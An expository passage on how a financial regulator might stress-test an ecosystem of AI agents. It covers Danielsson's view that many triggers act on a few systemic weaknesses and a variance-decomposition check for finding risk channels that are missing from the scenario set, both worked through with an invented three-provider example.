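A regulator could keep adding events to the set and still misunderstand the danger. Danielsson argues that "a list of triggers is not a systemic-risk analysis", because many triggers act on a few weaknesses. For AI in finance, Danielsson names four weaknesses: cyberattacks on a stressed system, firms and authorities relying on the same few models, supervisors who are slower than the AI they supervise, and AI that moves money to safety so fast that crises speed up. Danielsson's paper with Uthemann traces crises since 1763 to three older weaknesses: too much borrowing, a rush for safe assets under stress, and the difficulty of seeing who is exposed to what.

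On this view, a long list of scenarios gives false comfort because firms may prepare for each named event and leave the weakness in place. Danielsson also thinks ranking threats by severity is misleading, because whenever firms absorb an attack on a calm day, everyone concludes that attacks of that size are manageable.

Scenarios are a way to probe for weaknesses, and the five shocks overlap because more than one of them can expose the same weakness. If only 100 of A's 500 customers have a working backup, the ecosystem depends too heavily on A, whether the regulator discovers this by simulating a flood, a faulty update or a government order.

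| Weakness | Shocks that test it |
|---|---|
| No working substitute | Outage, withdrawal, price rise |
| Too little spare capacity | Outage, surge in demand |
| Errors that nobody notices | Faulty update, malicious inputs |
| Agents with too much power to act or spread instructions | Compromised update, malicious inputs |

This reply is strong for the first two weaknesses, because almost any event that removes a provider will expose a missing backup or a full data centre. It is weaker for unnoticed errors. A deployer whose daily sample catches a 3% error rate may still miss a fault that affects only sessions left idle for an hour, so passing one test of this kind is weak evidence that the deployer would pass another.

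The reply also works only if the regulator acts on the weakness. If A's customers respond to a failed test by buying backup from C, they will pass a test that removes A but fail one that removes the cloud that A and C both run on. The regulator can guard against this by changing the trigger from year to year while keeping its severity similar.

Given Danielsson's point about stress, the same outage should be tested twice, once on a normal day and once when the system is already strained. If B and C had only 2 spare units between them instead of 10, they would refuse 28 of the 30 units that switch to them, and A's outage would stop 480 deployers instead of 400. With that change, the five shocks can serve as a reasonable set of tests for the weaknesses in the table. They cannot reveal a weakness that nobody has thought to look for, and Danielsson warns that crises tend to start where no one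 is looking.

### A check for missing scenarios

Reverse stress testing can reveal new causes of a known failure, but only those that someone thinks of. Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.13 suggests a statistical check that relies less on imagination.

The regulator estimates the same risk in two ways. From the bottom up, it adds up the risk from individual agents, based on what they can do, how well their deployers control them and how they are connected. From the top down, it predicts the total from a few observable drivers, such as the share of work that runs on one model, the agents' autonomy and the time since anyone last reviewed them. The theorem splits the variation in the bottom-up risk, R, into two parts:

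variance of R = variance explained by the drivers + residual

The two estimates agree completely only if the residual is zero, meaning the drivers include everything relevant to the risk. A large residual suggests that something other than the drivers is affecting the agents.

Nagaraj and Lee illustrate this with three drivers, which account for a variance of 1.74, and random noise with a variance of 0.09. The drivers then explain 1.74 / 1.83, or 95%, of the variation. Adding a hidden channel with a variance of 1.44 raises the residual variance to 1.53, and the drivers then explain only 53%.

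Suppose the regulator in the invented ecosystem uses the three providers' shares as its drivers. It would then expect a failure at C to stop 200 deployers. If some of C's failures stop 700, the extra 500 are a sign that C shares something with A. By tracing those deployers' connections, the regulator would find the cloud company and, with it, a scenario it had left out.

The gap could come from a hidden supplier or from contagion, so the regulator would still need deliberate experiments to tell which. Adding another driver will always improve the fit to old data, even if the driver is irrelevant, so the regulator should check whether the new driver also improves predictions for data not used in the fit.

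A more serious problem is that both estimates can omit the same risk. The theorem assumes that the bottom-up figure reflects the full state of the system, but a real regulator can add up only the risks it knows about. If it leaves the cloud out of its list of dependencies, neither estimate will include it, and the two may agree perfectly. Danielsson similarly warns that authorities using the same AI models as the firms they supervise miss the same risks as those firms, then treat the agreement as evidence that all is well.

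The regulator should therefore compare its predictions with recorded losses as well as with its own bottom-up estimate. Even this would not reveal a channel that has never operated, such as a cloud failure that did not occur during the period covered by the data, because it would have caused no losses and so no gap between the predictions and the record.

Exercises can supply some of the missing evidence. The regulator could ask a sample of deployers to run their agents for an hour without each supplier in turn, including small suppliers considered unimportant. If removing a minor login service stopped a third of the agents when the drivers predicted almost no effect, the regulator would add the loss of that service to the scenario set.
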